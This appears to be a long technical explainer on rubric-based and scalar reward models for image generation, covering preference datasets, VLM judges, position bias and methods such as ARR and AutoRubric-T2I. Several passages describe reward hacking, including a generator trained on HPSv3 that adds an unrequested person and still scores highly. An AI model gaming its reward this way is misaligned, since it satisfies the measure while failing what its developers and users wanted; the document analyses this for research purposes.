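# Rubric-based reward models for image generation and visual reasoning

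## How image reward models moved from one score to written criteria

A reward model estimates how good another model's output is, and developers use the estimate to improve that other model. In text-to-image work, the other model is an image generator such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX, which turns a written prompt into a picture. The generator first learns from very large collections of captioned pictures. This teaches it what such pictures look like, but not exactly what the person writing a prompt wants. It may draw four objects when the prompt asks for three, give a hand six fingers, or put gibberish on a sign. People spot these faults at a glance, but no developer can pay them to check every image in a training run. Developers instead collect human judgements once, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score the generator's images from then on. Training then updates the generator's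 weights to make images like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Until about 2025, image reward models nearly always gave each image a single score. Newer models use a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "the sign reads OPEN", sometimes with a weight for each criterion.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the first image scores

The raw material for a reward model is the preference pair: two images for the same prompt, with a label saying which one a person preferred. A scalar reward model learns from such pairs to give each image one number and no reasons. The usual link between numbers and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It makes the probability that image A beats image B depend only on the difference between their scores:

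P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the model gives A a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the image the person chose. In the first example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a wrong prediction changes the weights more than a right one. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so a score has meaning only relative to another image's score.

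Three families of image scores grew out of this idea in 2023. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where people typed their own prompts and chose between two images. They created PickScore by using 583,747 of these choices to tune CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space where matching ones lie close together. PickScore agreed with users on 70.5% of held-out pairs, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing, under a rule that gives half credit around ties. The experts' low score is understandable, since they did not know what the users had in mind when writing the prompts.

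*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used trained annotators, who compared 136,892 pairs of images. They gave each image separate ratings for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the images. The reward model learned only from the rankings, so its output omitted the ratings, which gave some indication of why annotators preferred one image to another.

The third family is the Human Preference Score (HPS) series. *Human Preference Score* (2023) tuned CLIP on choices from a Discord community, a source that the survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) describes as strongly biased toward certain styles. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) used a larger collection of 798,090 choices. For *HPSv3* (2025), Ma, Shui and colleagues gathered 1.17 million comparisons, including some with real photographs, and replaced CLIP with a vision-language model (VLM),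 which takes images and text as input and normally answers in text. An added layer turns the VLM's internal features into a score. The model also outputs a spread around each score, intended to reduce the harm from doubtful labels. Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy came from switching to the VLM. On the researchers' own test pairs, CLIP reached 63.5%, the VLM with an ordinary pairwise loss 76.3%, and the VLM with the spread 76.9%.

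Those test pairs come from the same collection as HPSv3's training data. For *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) assembled pairs from newer generators, on which ImageReward picked the human favourite 54.0% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports that on the same pairs HPSv3 scores 60.2% and GPT-5, prompted as a judge without training for the task, scores 70.5%. Hu and colleagues had removed pairs that nine VLM judges found easy, which lowers accuracy. GPT-5 was one of the nine, so the filter, if anything, lowered its score relative to the others.

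### What one number leaves out

Suppose the prompt is "a bakery window at dusk, three round loaves on a blue shelf, a sign that reads OPEN". One image has lovely evening light but four loaves. Another has three loaves but flat light and a misspelt sign. A scalar reward model may score both 1.1, and a developer cannot tell from the scores that the images fail in different ways, or which failure the next round of training will make more common.

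A single score may also weigh aesthetic quality against prompt match differently than a user would. *Human Preference Score* found that its score puts more weight on aesthetic quality, and less on the match between image and prompt, than plain CLIP similarity does. Kirstain and colleagues noticed the same tendency in PickScore, which often scored the prettier image higher, sometimes even when it was less faithful to the prompt.

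For ranking finished images this is tolerable. In training it is worse, because the generator keeps moving towards whatever the score favours. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what its designers meant it to measure. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, give an example from a generator that they had trained for 500 steps to maximise HPSv3. The prompt asked for a conical chef hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. The generator added a person nobody had asked for, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. This is one picture, chosen by the makers of a rival method, and it cannot show how common the problem is. The explanation they offer, a taste for human-centred compositions, does fit a table in Ma and colleagues: images from FLUX.1-dev average 11.70 on prompts about characters and 10.43 over all prompts. (Perhaps FLUX is simply good at drawing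 characters.)

A VLM that compares two images and explains its choice is prone to position bias, a tendency to prefer an output because of where it appears in the comparison, often the first place. A scalar reward model that sees one image at a time cannot have this bias. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) shuffles the order, asks the judge five times and takes the majority verdict, which averages some of the bias away. Hu and colleagues ask once in each order and count both verdicts, so position bias lowers the judge's score. A judge that always picks the first image gets exactly half of the verdicts right.

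### Where the idea of written criteria came from

Checklists for images are older than rubric rewards. The best-known example is the Davidsonian Scene Graph, by Jaemin Cho and colleagues. A language model splits the prompt into its smallest separate claims and turns each into a yes/no question, such as "Is there a shelf?", "Is the shelf blue?" or "Does the sign read OPEN?" It also records which questions depend on others, so the question about the shelf's colour is dropped if there is no shelf. A VLM answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of yes answers. Hu and colleagues say these methods are more robust than CLIP similarity on prompts that combine several objects and attributes.

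But every question on such a list comes from the prompt, so it leaves out qualities that people care about but prompts don't mention, such as natural hands and decent lighting. Kao and colleagues criticize VLM judges more generally because their criteria are written by hand or by rule of thumb rather than learned from human choices. In their tests, such judges were up to 10% worse than learned scalar models on the PickScore and HPS preference data.

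The missing half, getting criteria that track preferences, came from work on text in 2025.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model read a reference answer and write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, weighted by labels from "Essential" to "Optional". They trained a small language model on these rubrics and tested it on medical conversations. It scored 35.9% with these rubrics, 34.8% with human-written ones, 32.0% when the rubric writer saw no reference answer, and 23.9% when the judge had no rubric and gave a mark out of ten. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

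In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show a language model a preferred and a rejected answer and ask for criteria that separate them, including both hard rules stated in the prompt and broader principles. The same model must then use the rubric to predict the preference, and the pair stays in the training set only if the prediction matches the human label. They use the remaining examples to train a rubric writer, which sees only the prompt, and a judge. With both built on an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy averaged 70.1% over their benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for the untuned model prompted to do both jobs. So asking a model to write a rubric first is not enough by itself. A model that has seen both answers can also pass the filter by describing the preferred one, and such a rubric would be little help in judging other answers to the same prompt.

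Auto-Rubric, the third of these text methods, requires no training. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write criteria that explain one preference pair at a time, and revise them if a judge using them picks the wrong answer. An algorithm then selects a small set of criteria that overlap in meaning as little as possible. The process settled after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria under five headings. An 8-billion-parameter judge with this rubric scored 80.91% on RewardBench 2, a text benchmark, compared with 78.20% for a scalar reward model built on 26 million pairs. The same judge scored about 75% without the rubric, so most of its performance did not come from the 70 pairs.

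Xie and colleagues use one rubric for all prompts, which seems to conflict with what Gunjal and colleagues found about generic lists, but the two lists were built differently. Gunjal and colleagues gave equal weights to a handful of stock criteria, while Xie and colleagues selected theirs for agreement with human choices. Researchers still disagree about whether image systems should use a general rubric or a new one for each prompt.

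The names in this field are a trap. Four separate works have nearly the same one:

- Auto-Rubric is the text-only method of Xie and colleagues. The name appears in one version of the paper's title and not in another.
- AutoRubric is about visual reasoning. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRubric*, build criteria from the steps that a model's successful solutions have in common.
- AutoRubric-T2I, by Kao and colleagues, learns weighted criteria for text-to-image generation.
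- *Auto-Rubric as Reward* carries the approach of Xie and colleagues over to image generation and editing. It refers to their method as "AutoRubric" and to the visual reasoning work as "AutoRubric-R1V", which does not help.

There is even a fifth, a software package for grading text with rubrics, which Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe.

### From rubric to verdict

A generative reward model writes out criteria or a critique before giving its verdict. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes the rubric-based kind as obtaining criteria, judging the output against them, and then combining the judgements into a reward. The rubric writer is the model that produces the rubric and the judge is the model that applies it, though one model can do both.

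For the bakery prompt, a rubric writer might produce the four criteria below. The judge then looks at each image and fills in the last two columns.

| Criterion | Weight | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign reads OPEN | 3 | yes | no |
| There are exactly three round loaves | 3 | no | yes |
| The shelf is blue | 2 | yes | yes |
| The light looks like dusk | 2 | yes | no |

The simplest way to compare two images is to add up the weights of the criteria each one meets and divide by the total weight. Image A gets 7 out of 10 and image B gets 5 out of 10, so A wins. A developer who disagrees can see where to object. If the loaves had a weight of 5 and the sign a weight of 1, B would win by 7 to 5 with the same findings from the judge. The weights therefore matter as much as the wording of the criteria, and a person or a model has to choose them.

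The alternative is to give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues tried both and got better results overall with the single score; they call fixed weighted sums brittle. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer a separate call to the judge for each criterion, citing evidence that a judge assessing several qualities at once conflates them. A single score also loses some of the transparency that made rubrics attractive.

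Judges can also disagree about whether a clear criterion is met. When Rao and Callison-Burch gave two strong judges the same expert-written yes/no criteria for research reports, the judges agreed on 78.5% of the individual decisions. The same survey also warns of reward hacking, in which a model in training exploits gaps in the rubric or mistakes by the judge to raise its rubric score without improving its overall quality.

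### How the reward changes the model

Most of the systems that use rubrics for training rely on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The policy is the model being trained, which can be an image generator, a VLM or the reward model itself. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of outputs (Gunjal and colleagues used 16), and the judge scores them all. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and usually divides by the standard deviation. Four bakery images with rewards of 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 average 0.5, so their adjusted rewards are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the first image more likely and the last less likely, within limits that stop the policy from changing too much at once. Text models assign a probability to every word they produce, which the update can adjust, but image generators that remove noise in steps don't directly provide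 a probability for the finished picture. Flow-GRPO, the version that Kao and colleagues use, adds randomness to the steps so that each has a probability that training can raise or lower.

Subtracting the group's average score cancels the effect of even a sensible criterion if every image meets it or every image fails it, because the criterion adds the same amount to every score. If all four images have a blue shelf, the generator learns nothing from the shelf criterion.

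### Tests of judges and tests of image generators

Papers on rubric rewards report two kinds of benchmark results, which measure different things. Tests of judges measure how often a reward model picks the same output as human labelers from existing pairs.

- HPDv3, the data behind HPSv3, has a test set of pairwise human choices between images for the same prompt.
- Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: text-to-image generation, image editing, answers that mix text and images, and visual reasoning. It differs a good deal from the first version by Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, which has 5,211 pairs of VLM answers and no generated images to judge.
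- VL-RewardBench has 1,250 pairs of text answers to questions about images, more than half of them about things that a VLM wrongly reports seeing.

A test of image generators gives them prompts and checks the images they produce. It evaluates a reward model only indirectly, by testing a generator trained with that model.

- GenEval uses object detectors to check which objects appear, how many, where and in what colour, as Ghosh (2023), in *GenEval*, explains. It has 553 prompts, and little room is left at the top: *RAISE* (2026), a method that refines images over several rounds without any training, scores 0.94 out of 1.
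- DPG-Bench uses long prompts that describe several objects with their attributes and relations.
- TIIF tests how well generators follow instructions, with short and long wordings of the same request.
- UniGenBench++ breaks the match between prompt and image into many narrow skills and scores each one.

DPG-Bench, TIIF and UniGenBench++ use a VLM to check images. A generator trained against a VLM judge is therefore tested by a model similar to the one that supplied its reward, and some of its gain may come from fitting the biases of VLM judges. GenEval's object detectors are less exposed to this problem, but they don't measure how good an image looks.

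## Auto-Rubric as Reward: criteria written from a hundred preference pairs

The text method of Xie and colleagues needed only 70 preference pairs to produce a rubric that improved a judge. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (ARR), which Juanxi Tian, Fengyuan Liu and colleagues published in May 2026 and have since revised, tries much the same thing with images, using as few as 100 pairs. A VLM explains why one image in each pair beat the other, and a language model condenses the explanations into a couple of pages of criteria. ARR adds these to the judge's prompt without changing the judge's weights. Tian and colleagues then train an image generator on the judge's choices.

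### From a hundred pairs to one rubric

The pairs come from ShareGPT-4o-Image, a collection of about 92,000 text-to-image and editing samples made with GPT-4o. It does not record human votes, and Tian and colleagues do not explain who decided which image in each pair was better.

For every pair, a VLM sees the prompt, the preferred image and the rejected one, and writes five candidate rubrics that explain the choice. The instructions ask for each rubric to cover a separate quality, such as whether an object is present or the layout is right, and to be a yes/no criterion that a judge could check on a single image. They forbid comparative wording, since "sharper than the other image" would be useless for any other pair.

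A separate call to a frozen model then checks whether each candidate rubric leads to choosing the preferred image. If it doesn't, the model rewrites the rubric using the checker's criticism, up to five times. About 87% of candidates pass at the first attempt, and Tian and colleagues discard fewer than 4%. For 100 pairs with five candidates each, that is about 435 of 500 passing at once and fewer than 20 discarded.

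Many candidate rubrics would probably pass this filter even if they added nothing, because Gemini 3.1 Pro already picks the human favourite in 76.6% of HPDv3's test pairs without a rubric. The checker also tests each rubric only on the pair it came from, a weakness it shares with OpenRubrics. From the description, the checker may even be given the human preference for that pair.

In the last step, a language model merges all the surviving candidates into one rubric, grouped by theme. The language model decides what to keep, a job that Xie and colleagues gave to an algorithm. The text-to-image rubric that Gemini 3.1 Pro produced has ten themes with four tips each. Some of the tips begin like this:

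- "Check for distorted limbs, unnatural hand shapes, or illogical object boundaries"
- "Evaluate spelling accuracy, grammar, and semantic coherence of written elements"
- "Assess reflections on water, glass, and metallic surfaces for physical plausibility"
- "Assess overall scene balance, depth, and arrangement of elements"

These are sensible things to look at, but they are no longer yes/no criteria. Some also overlap. For example, fur and skin texture come up under both "Texture and Material Fidelity" and "Detail Fidelity and Micro-Texture Rendering".

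A bigger gap is that none of the forty tips covers whether the image matches the prompt. For the bakery prompt, the rubric includes checks for a legible, correctly spelt sign and consistent shadows from the evening light, but none for the number of loaves or the colour of the shelf. The judge can still count the loaves, because it receives the prompt alongside the rubric.

The editing rubric has the same ten themes in the same order, reworded for edits. The requirement to follow the user's instruction comes from the fixed prompt around the rubric. Two rubrics learned from different examples are unlikely to match this closely by chance. They seem to reflect a VLM's general criteria for a good picture, with only a modest influence from the examples.

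ARR's merged rubric is general in use, since the judge is given the same text for every prompt. The experiments use one stored rubric per task and configuration. Tian and colleagues call their rubrics "prompt-specific", but that describes only the candidates, each of which explains a choice for one prompt.

### What the rubric adds to a judge

The judge receives the rubric, the prompt and both images in a single call, and must rank one image above the other. It gives its ranking before its reason, so the written reason cannot have influenced the ranking, though a model that reasons privately before answering may already have gone through the criteria. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the human label, first without the rubric and then with it. EditReward-Bench tests how well judges evaluate 13 kinds of image edit.

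| Judge | HPDv3 | Multimodal RewardBench 2, text-to-image | Multimodal RewardBench 2, editing | EditReward-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2 → 70.2 | 57.6 → 62.7 | 59.2 → 65.5 | 54.0 → 57.2 |
| GPT-5 | 72.4 → 76.1 | 70.5 → 74.7 | 73.8 → 77.5 | 57.5 → 61.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6 → 78.3 | 75.1 → 78.9 | 77.4 → 79.2 | 61.2 → 63.3 |

The rubric improves the score in all twelve cases, by 1.7 to 6.3 points. The choice of judge matters more. On the text-to-image pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, Gemini without a rubric beats Qwen with one by 12.4 points. On HPDv3, its own dataset, HPSv3 (76.9%) still slightly beats GPT-5 with a rubric.

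The accuracies with the rubric varied by only 0.1 to 0.4 points over three runs, but a separate experiment on HPDv3 suggests more uncertainty. Gemini scored 75.9% there without a rubric and 79.2% with its own rubric, a gain of 3.3 points compared with 1.7 in the table. Differences of a point or two in these results may therefore not be reliable.

Tian and colleagues also varied the number of candidate rubrics per pair, with Qwen as the judge on HPDv3. Accuracy was 67.2% with no rubric, 69.8% with one candidate, 70.2% with five, 72.1% with ten and 74.4% with twenty. They take this as evidence that finer criteria capture more of what people care about. That may be right, but one would expect later explanations of the same pair to add less than earlier ones, and accuracy rose by only 0.4 points from one candidate to five, then by 4.2 points from five to twenty.

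Auto-Rubric as Reward keeps five candidates per pair as the default because of cost, which is also puzzling. Twenty candidates for each of 100 pairs means 2,000 rubrics, but a VLM has to write and check them only once. After that, each comparison takes one call to the judge, however many candidates went into the rubric. Going from five candidates to twenty gained 4.2 points, more than the 3.0 gained by using the default rubric instead of none.

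### Position bias

To measure position bias, Tian and colleagues ran each judge on HPDv3 twice, once with the images in their original order and once with them swapped. The original order evidently puts the human favourite first in most pairs, because swapping would barely change the accuracy if the favourite came first in half of them. Each cell below gives the accuracy in the original order, the accuracy after the swap, and the gap between them in points.

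| Judge | No rubric | Rubric | Rubric written with human-chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5 / 49.9 (34.6) | 86.0 / 54.4 (31.6) | 90.1 / 79.8 (10.3) |
| GPT-5 | 88.7 / 56.1 (32.6) | 90.2 / 62.0 (28.2) | 93.4 / 84.1 (9.3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 / 61.5 (30.2) | 92.2 / 64.4 (27.8) | 95.2 / 86.3 (8.9) |

After the swap, Qwen without a rubric does no better than chance. If the preferred image always comes first in the original order, these figures mean that Qwen picks the first image about 67% of the time. Stronger models are hardly better, as Gemini's gap differs from Qwen's by only 4.4 points.

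The rubric narrows the gap between the two image orders by 2.4 to 4.4 points. Most of the accuracy gain comes after the swap. Qwen gains 1.5 points in the original order and 4.5 in the swapped order, and the other two show the same pattern. But a gap of around 30 points remains, even though the judge is instructed to ignore image order.

The results in the last column are much more impressive. For this version, Tian and colleagues added a set of human-chosen example preferences, each with a written rationale, to the prompt that produces the rubric. The gap falls to about 10 points, and average accuracy rises to 85.0% for Qwen and 90.8% for Gemini. That would put an untrained 8-billion-parameter judge 8 points ahead of HPSv3. The examples come from the training part of the same benchmark, so they show the VLM what HPDv3's own labelers like. Even so, the effect is surprisingly large for a handful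 of examples used only to write a rubric. The main comparison of judges does not include this version.

Other tests confirm that the order of images affects current judges' verdicts. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) reports that swapping two edited images reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5's verdicts, while repeating the question reversed 10.5%. In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed judges rows of two to four result images from computer vision papers and asked which was best on a named criterion, counting the source paper's claimed winner as the right answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the same image in every order on only 64.7% of the questions. It tended to favour the last image in that test, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the task and how the question is presented.

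Asking the judge to compare the images in both orders takes less work than using a rubric. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the judge favours one image over the other in each order, as log-odds, and adds the two values. Suppose a judge favours image A by 0.4 on its merits and also favours whichever image comes first by 1.0. With A first, the value for A is 1.4. With A second, it is −0.6, and a developer who asked only in that order would conclude that B is better. The sum is 0.8 in favour of A, because the preference for the first position cancels.

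To test this, they had Qwen3-VL-8B pick the best of eight images and measured how much its picks improved a version of the Human Preference Score, as a percentage of the largest possible improvement. Asking about each pair in one order achieved 47.7%. Asking in both orders and counting votes achieved 56.1%, and the full method, which adds the log-odds and includes a rule for resolving cycles, achieved 64.2%. The full method needs no written criteria, but it takes twice as many calls as asking in one order. It also beat the one-order version as a reward for training a generator. A developer could combine it with a rubric.

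### Rubric Policy Optimization

Tian and colleagues use the rubric to train an image generator with Rubric Policy Optimization (RPO), which resembles GRPO with a group of two. The generator makes two images for a prompt, and the judge uses the stored rubric to pick one. The winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser gets −0.1. RPO uses these numbers directly as the adjusted rewards, without subtracting a group average.

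During training, FLUX.1-dev removes the noise from each picture in eight steps. Every step that led to the winning image gets the full +1, and every step that led to the losing one gets −0.1. For each step, the training objective contains the term

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

Here A is the reward and r is the probability of that step under the updated generator divided by its probability before the update. The clip function replaces any r below 0.8 with 0.8 and any r above 1.2 with 1.2. RPO averages these terms over all the steps of both images, subtracts a small penalty for drifting from the original generator, and changes the weights to raise the result.

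If the judge picks bakery image A, the one with the correct sign and four loaves, the objective without the penalty starts at (1 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.45, because every r is 1 before the update. An update that makes each of A's steps 10% more likely and each of B's 5% less likely raises it to (1.10 − 0.095) / 2 = 0.5025. If one of A's steps became 30% more likely, the clip would cap the increase counted in the objective at 20%, so making that step even more likely would add nothing. Likewise, if one of B's steps became 30% less likely, only a 20% decrease would count.

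The uneven rewards equal 0.45 for each image, plus 0.55 for the winner and minus 0.55 for the loser. Only the 0.55 term depends on the judge. The shared 0.45 rewards the generator regardless of which images it produced. This effect averages out over many samples but makes individual updates noisier.

So the generator gets one bit of information per pair, however many criteria the judge's prompt contains. Training makes every step that produced image A more likely, including those that drew the fourth loaf. The reward doesn't indicate whether A won because of its sign or its light, or whether the decision was close. All eight steps receive the same number, though Tian and colleagues describe the reward as dense. They also argue that rewards should preserve the separate dimensions of human preference, but their method lists those dimensions separately only in the judge's prompt and combines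 them in the reward.

A rubric can therefore affect training only by changing which image wins. On HPDv3, the rubric raises Gemini's accuracy by 1.7 points, so at least 1.7% of its verdicts change. The share is higher if the rubric also makes some correct verdicts wrong.

RPO also calls the judge only once per pair, in one order. With Qwen as the judge and the rubric in its prompt, accuracy on HPDv3 was 54.4% after the swap. If that held in training, almost half of the updates would favor the worse image in pairs where the better one came second. Both images come from the same generator, so these errors should add noise without steering the generator in any particular direction. They would still waste a good part of the signal, and calling the judge in both orders would recover some of it.

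Tian and colleagues rate ARR's risk of reward hacking as low, partly because the judge's weights stay fixed while the generator trains. Fixed weights are not much protection, since a generator can learn to exploit a blind spot just as well when the judge doesn't change. A rubric with forty tips about lighting, texture and anatomy, and none about matching the prompt, could well leave such a blind spot. They argue for the low rating from ARR's design and don't measure reward hacking in their experiments.

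### The rubric's share of the gain

The main results compare the trained generators with the original ones, which makes the rubric look responsible for the whole improvement. A longer table in the appendix adds runs in which the same judge chose the winners without a rubric. The table below covers the runs judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first five rows are for FLUX.1-dev, and the last two are for the editing model Qwen-Image-Edit-2509.

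| Test | Before training | Trained without rubric | Trained with rubric | Rubric's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 21% |
| DPG-Bench | 83.84 | 85.02 | 85.76 | 39% |
| TIIF | 71.09 | 75.69 | 76.85 | 20% |
| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 60.97 | 64.76 | 65.89 | 23% |
| UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.42 | 72.13 | 72.93 | 23% |
| GEdit-Bench | 7.54 | 7.79 | 7.85 | 19% |
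| ImgEdit | 4.35 | 4.39 | 4.43 | 50% |

On most of these tests, about four fifths of the gain comes from training on Gemini's choices and the rest from the rubric. The 50% for ImgEdit means little because the total improvement there is only 0.08.

Switching to a stronger judge again helps more than giving the weaker one a rubric. On GenEval, FLUX scores 0.72 with Qwen as the judge, 0.74 when Qwen has a rubric, and 0.76 with GPT-5 and no rubric.

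The rubric's contribution is small but probably real. Three judges and two tasks make six pairs of training runs, with and without a rubric, and the run with the rubric scored higher on every test in all six pairs. If the rubric made no difference, it would come out ahead in all six by chance about once in 64 tries. A second image generator, BAGEL, also does better with the rubric. The size of the effect is less certain because the tables show only one training run per setting.

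The reason for the improvement on GenEval is unclear, because the published rubric has no criteria for whether the things GenEval checks match the prompt. Better-formed objects may be easier for GenEval's detectors to recognise, or the long list of tips may make the judge evaluate everything more carefully.

GPT-5, which grades GEdit-Bench, does not seem to favor the editor trained on its own choices. It gave that editor 7.72 and the one trained on Gemini's choices 7.85.

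### Do judges lack criteria or knowledge?

Tian and colleagues argue from these results that VLM judges have already learned what people prefer but lack a stable "interface" for applying it, meaning a list of separate criteria. If this is right, developers should work on better rubrics. But better wording won't help much if judges often can't detect the faults that the criteria describe. In that case, the judges themselves need to improve.

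The position-bias results give the claim some support, since a judge that changes its answer when two images swap places is not making full use of what it can see. But the criteria alone removed only about a tenth of that bias. The version with human-chosen examples removed most of it, but because those examples also added information about what the labelers like, they could have worked by supplying either an interface or knowledge.

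A cleaner test is to ask a judge about one quality at a time, since a direct question should bring out any knowledge it has. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson did this for several attributes. To test anatomy, they rendered a 3D human body, half of the time with its joints bent in impossible ways, and asked whether the body was anatomically correct. A human evaluator got 78.2% right. GPT-4o got 51.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0%, both close to guessing. The models often rejected possible poses, such as running or kicking a ball.

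They did better at judging composition, meaning whether one household object was above, below, left or right of another as the prompt required. GPT-4o scored 75.2% and the human evaluator 99%.

Part of the anatomy test came close to directly testing the interface idea. Parthasarathy and colleagues asked the models to write down the joint angles before deciding, which splits a vague judgement into separate observations, much as a rubric does. The angles were reasonable, but the verdicts were no better, at 46% for the Gemini and GPT models and 54% for Claude. On this task, at least, the models could not draw the right conclusion from what they had observed.

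Another of the study's findings is more favorable to Tian and colleagues. People had rated pairs of generated images overall and on six attributes, and their overall ratings tracked every attribute except whether the requested objects were present. The models' overall ratings were related to the attributes in different ways. Claude's, for instance, depended heavily on whether the requested objects were present. A rubric could plausibly correct such differences, since it specifies what a judge should give weight to.

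All the commercial models in that study date from 2024 and have since been replaced, so its results cannot establish what ARR's judges can do. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested two of those judges on generated images with one obvious fault each, such as an extra finger. Human raters found the fault every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a fault in 99.4% of these images, but also in about half of the real photographs. It reported the fault, named the right region, picked the right box and chose the right description for only 53.3% of the faulty images. Qwen3-VL-8B, in the version without extended reasoning, reported a fault in 2 of the 475 faulty images (0.4%).

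One theme in ARR's rubric covers signs of AI generation. It probably adds little for a judge like Qwen, which almost never reports such signs when asked about them directly. Gemini has the opposite problem and may report signs that aren't there. But neither judge has to answer yes or no in a pairwise comparison, and a general tendency to over-report or under-report faults affects both images alike. A judge could therefore be better at choosing between two images than these figures suggest.

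The best evidence for hidden knowledge comes from *ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026), which used frozen VLMs to find anatomical faults in generated images of people. It used a separate call for each kind of fault, rewritten instructions, and labelled example images in the prompt. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of reported faults that are real, rose from 0.217 to 0.802 with no change to its weights. Burgess and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability.

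That jump overstates how much the method helped. About two thirds of the test images have a fault, so a detector that flagged every image would score about 0.81. GPT-4o's figures imply that it flagged about 87% of the faulty images and roughly half of the sound ones. Before the changes, it flagged about 14% of the faulty images and 7% of the sound ones. The examples made GPT-4o somewhat better at telling the two apart, but also much more likely to report a fault in any image.

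Even taken at face value, the result favors examples over written criteria. Without rewritten instructions or examples, GPT-4o scored 0.27 on the set Burgess and colleagues used to compare the parts of their system. Rewritten instructions alone raised its score to 0.36, and examples alone raised it to 0.82. The instructions did not improve the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score, but the examples raised it from 0.15 to 0.65. ARR shows the same pattern on position bias, where the rubric reduced Qwen's gap by 3 points and human-chosen examples reduced it by 24. If judges have knowledge that they fail to use, labelled pictures seem to help them use much more of it than a list of criteria does.

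Judges may make little use of the criteria they are given. Vu and colleagues replaced the named criterion in each question with "Which output is better overall?" and found that six judges kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy. This may be partly because the right answer was always the method proposed in the source paper or a variant of it, which may well look better overall. The result also may not carry over from a single named criterion to a rubric with forty tips. Still, ARR's rubric might help mainly by making the judge evaluate more carefully, whatever the tips are about. Tian and colleagues varied the model that wrote the rubric and the number of candidates behind it, but they didn't try an irrelevant rubric of the same length, which would have shown how much the content matters.

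## AutoRubric-T2I: choosing and weighting criteria by regression

ARR gives a judge forty tips and leaves the judge to weight them. AutoRubric-T2I, which Kao and colleagues published in the same month, sets the weights by regression. A VLM still writes the criteria, but a criterion stays in the rubric only if the judge's answers to it help predict which images people chose. The result is one rubric of about 20 weighted criteria, which the judge applies to every prompt.

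### A criterion as a variable

The judge sees one image at a time. It receives the prompt, the image and a single criterion, and has to answer "Yes" or "No". The probability it gives to "Yes" becomes the image's score on that criterion, so a doubtful case can score 0.6 instead of counting as a full yes. With scores s and weights w for N criteria, the reward for image A is

R(A) = w₁s₁(A) + w₂s₂(A) + … + w_N s_N(A)

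Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_N d_N)))

where d₁ is A's score on the first criterion minus B's, and so on. This is an ordinary logistic regression with one variable per criterion.

Suppose a rubric has three criteria: good lighting (weight 1.5), the right number of objects (0.8) and sharp detail (0.3). Two images show a bakery. Image A has better lighting than image B but shows four loaves, one too many. A scores 0.4 higher than B on lighting, 0.5 lower on the number of objects and 0.1 higher on detail. The weighted sum of these differences is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.03 = 0.23, which gives a 56% chance that a person prefers A. The better lighting outweighs the extra loaf because lighting has the larger weight.

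The regression chooses the weights that minimise

λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_N|) − Σ log P(the image the person chose)

with the sum running over all the training pairs. The paper's own equations for this loss leave out the minus sign, and minimising them as printed would favour weights that predict the wrong image. It must be a slip in the text, because the standard solver that Kao and colleagues used has the sign right.

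The first term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. The penalty grows by the same amount for every unit of weight, including the first, so a criterion gets a nonzero weight only if that reduces the prediction loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Most weights end up at exactly zero. A penalty on squared weights would be almost zero for a very small weight, so many small weights would remain.

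With the solver's settings, λ is 1, a weak penalty for the 256 pairs that Kao and colleagues use. When all other weights are zero, a criterion can get a nonzero weight if the preferred images score 0.008 higher on it, on average. Some redundant criteria therefore remain. For example, the rubric learned from HPDv3 with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge has three separate criteria for high resolution.

Kao and colleagues also discard criteria with negative weights, since a rubric that lowers the score when a criterion is met would be hard to interpret, and keep the top 20 of the rest. They seem to do this after fitting the regression, without refitting it, so the weights they keep come from a regression that included the discarded criteria.

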